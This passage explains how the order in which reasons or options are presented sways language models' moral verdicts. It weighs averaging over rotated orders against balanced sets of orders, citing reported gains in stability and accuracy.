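If order affects a model's verdicts, an obvious remedy is to ask in several orders and average the answers. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, worked out in November what this can achieve. Let y be 1 if an act is permissible and 0 if it is wrong, and let μ be the average, over all possible orders, of the probability that the model gives to "permissible". If we average over only some orders, chosen without favouring any, the expected squared error is

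(μ − y)² + the order variation that remains.

More orders shrink the second term, but they leave the first alone, because (μ − y)² is the error in the model's average opinion.

Suppose that an act is wrong, and a model gives "permissible" a probability of 90% in one order and 70% in the other. If the order is chosen at random, the expected squared error is (0.81 + 0.49)/2, or 0.65. Averaging the two probabilities removes the order effect, but the model still gives the wrong answer a probability of 80%, and the squared error only falls to 0.64.

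Averaging a model's answers across different orders improves accuracy more when its errors fall on both sides of the truth, or when the order causes the wrong answer. It always makes the model fairer, because two users who mention the same facts in different orders get the same advice.

Two reasons or two cases have only two orders to average. Six items have 720, so researchers usually choose a few by rotation, moving the first item to the end each time. For three items this gives ABC, BCA and CAB. Every item appears once in every position, but the items always follow each other in the same circular order, so ACB never appears. If A benefits from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A, rotation can't remove the effect.

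Yuan and Yuan proposed using a balanced set of orders that includes the reverse of each. They tested it on exam questions with six options, using six orders each time. For the model Qwen3.8-27B, rotation left 13.5% of the order variation, and the balanced set left 5.2%. They also proved that a check for order effects that uses the same rotations as the averaging can't detect what the averaging has missed. A developer who rotates the options and then tests by rotating them again may therefore overestimate how stable the model is.

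Greater stability brought only small gains in accuracy. Across seven models, the balanced set improved accuracy on the exam questions by an average of 0.69 percentage points over rotation, which missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. When Llama 3.1 judged other models' answers, the new method reduced its flip rate on order-sensitive items from 23.5% to 19.7% but raised its accuracy by only 0.06 points. The developer of a moral judge would not have the answer keys used in these tasks, and so could see the flips disappear but be unable to check whether the verdicts had improved.

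Putting all the reasons into one message is an easier remedy, since Tennant and colleagues found no significant average shift towards the last reason in that format. But changing the format can itself change the models' recommendations, which flipped in 10% to 24% of cases between conversations that gave both reasons at once and conversations that gave them separately.

Averaging can also conceal useful information. If a model firmly recommends acting when asked in one order and firmly recommends against it when asked in the other, its average score is 0, the same as that of a model that considers the dilemma balanced in both. Voting has a similar problem. Feng and colleagues showed that a judge strongly influenced by position tends to produce tied votes when both orders count equally, even if it leans towards the right answer overall. Its measured accuracy then depends heavily on how ties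 are handled. An adviser that considers a question in both orders and reaches opposite answers should tell the user and give the reasons on each side, instead of reporting the average as its considered view.
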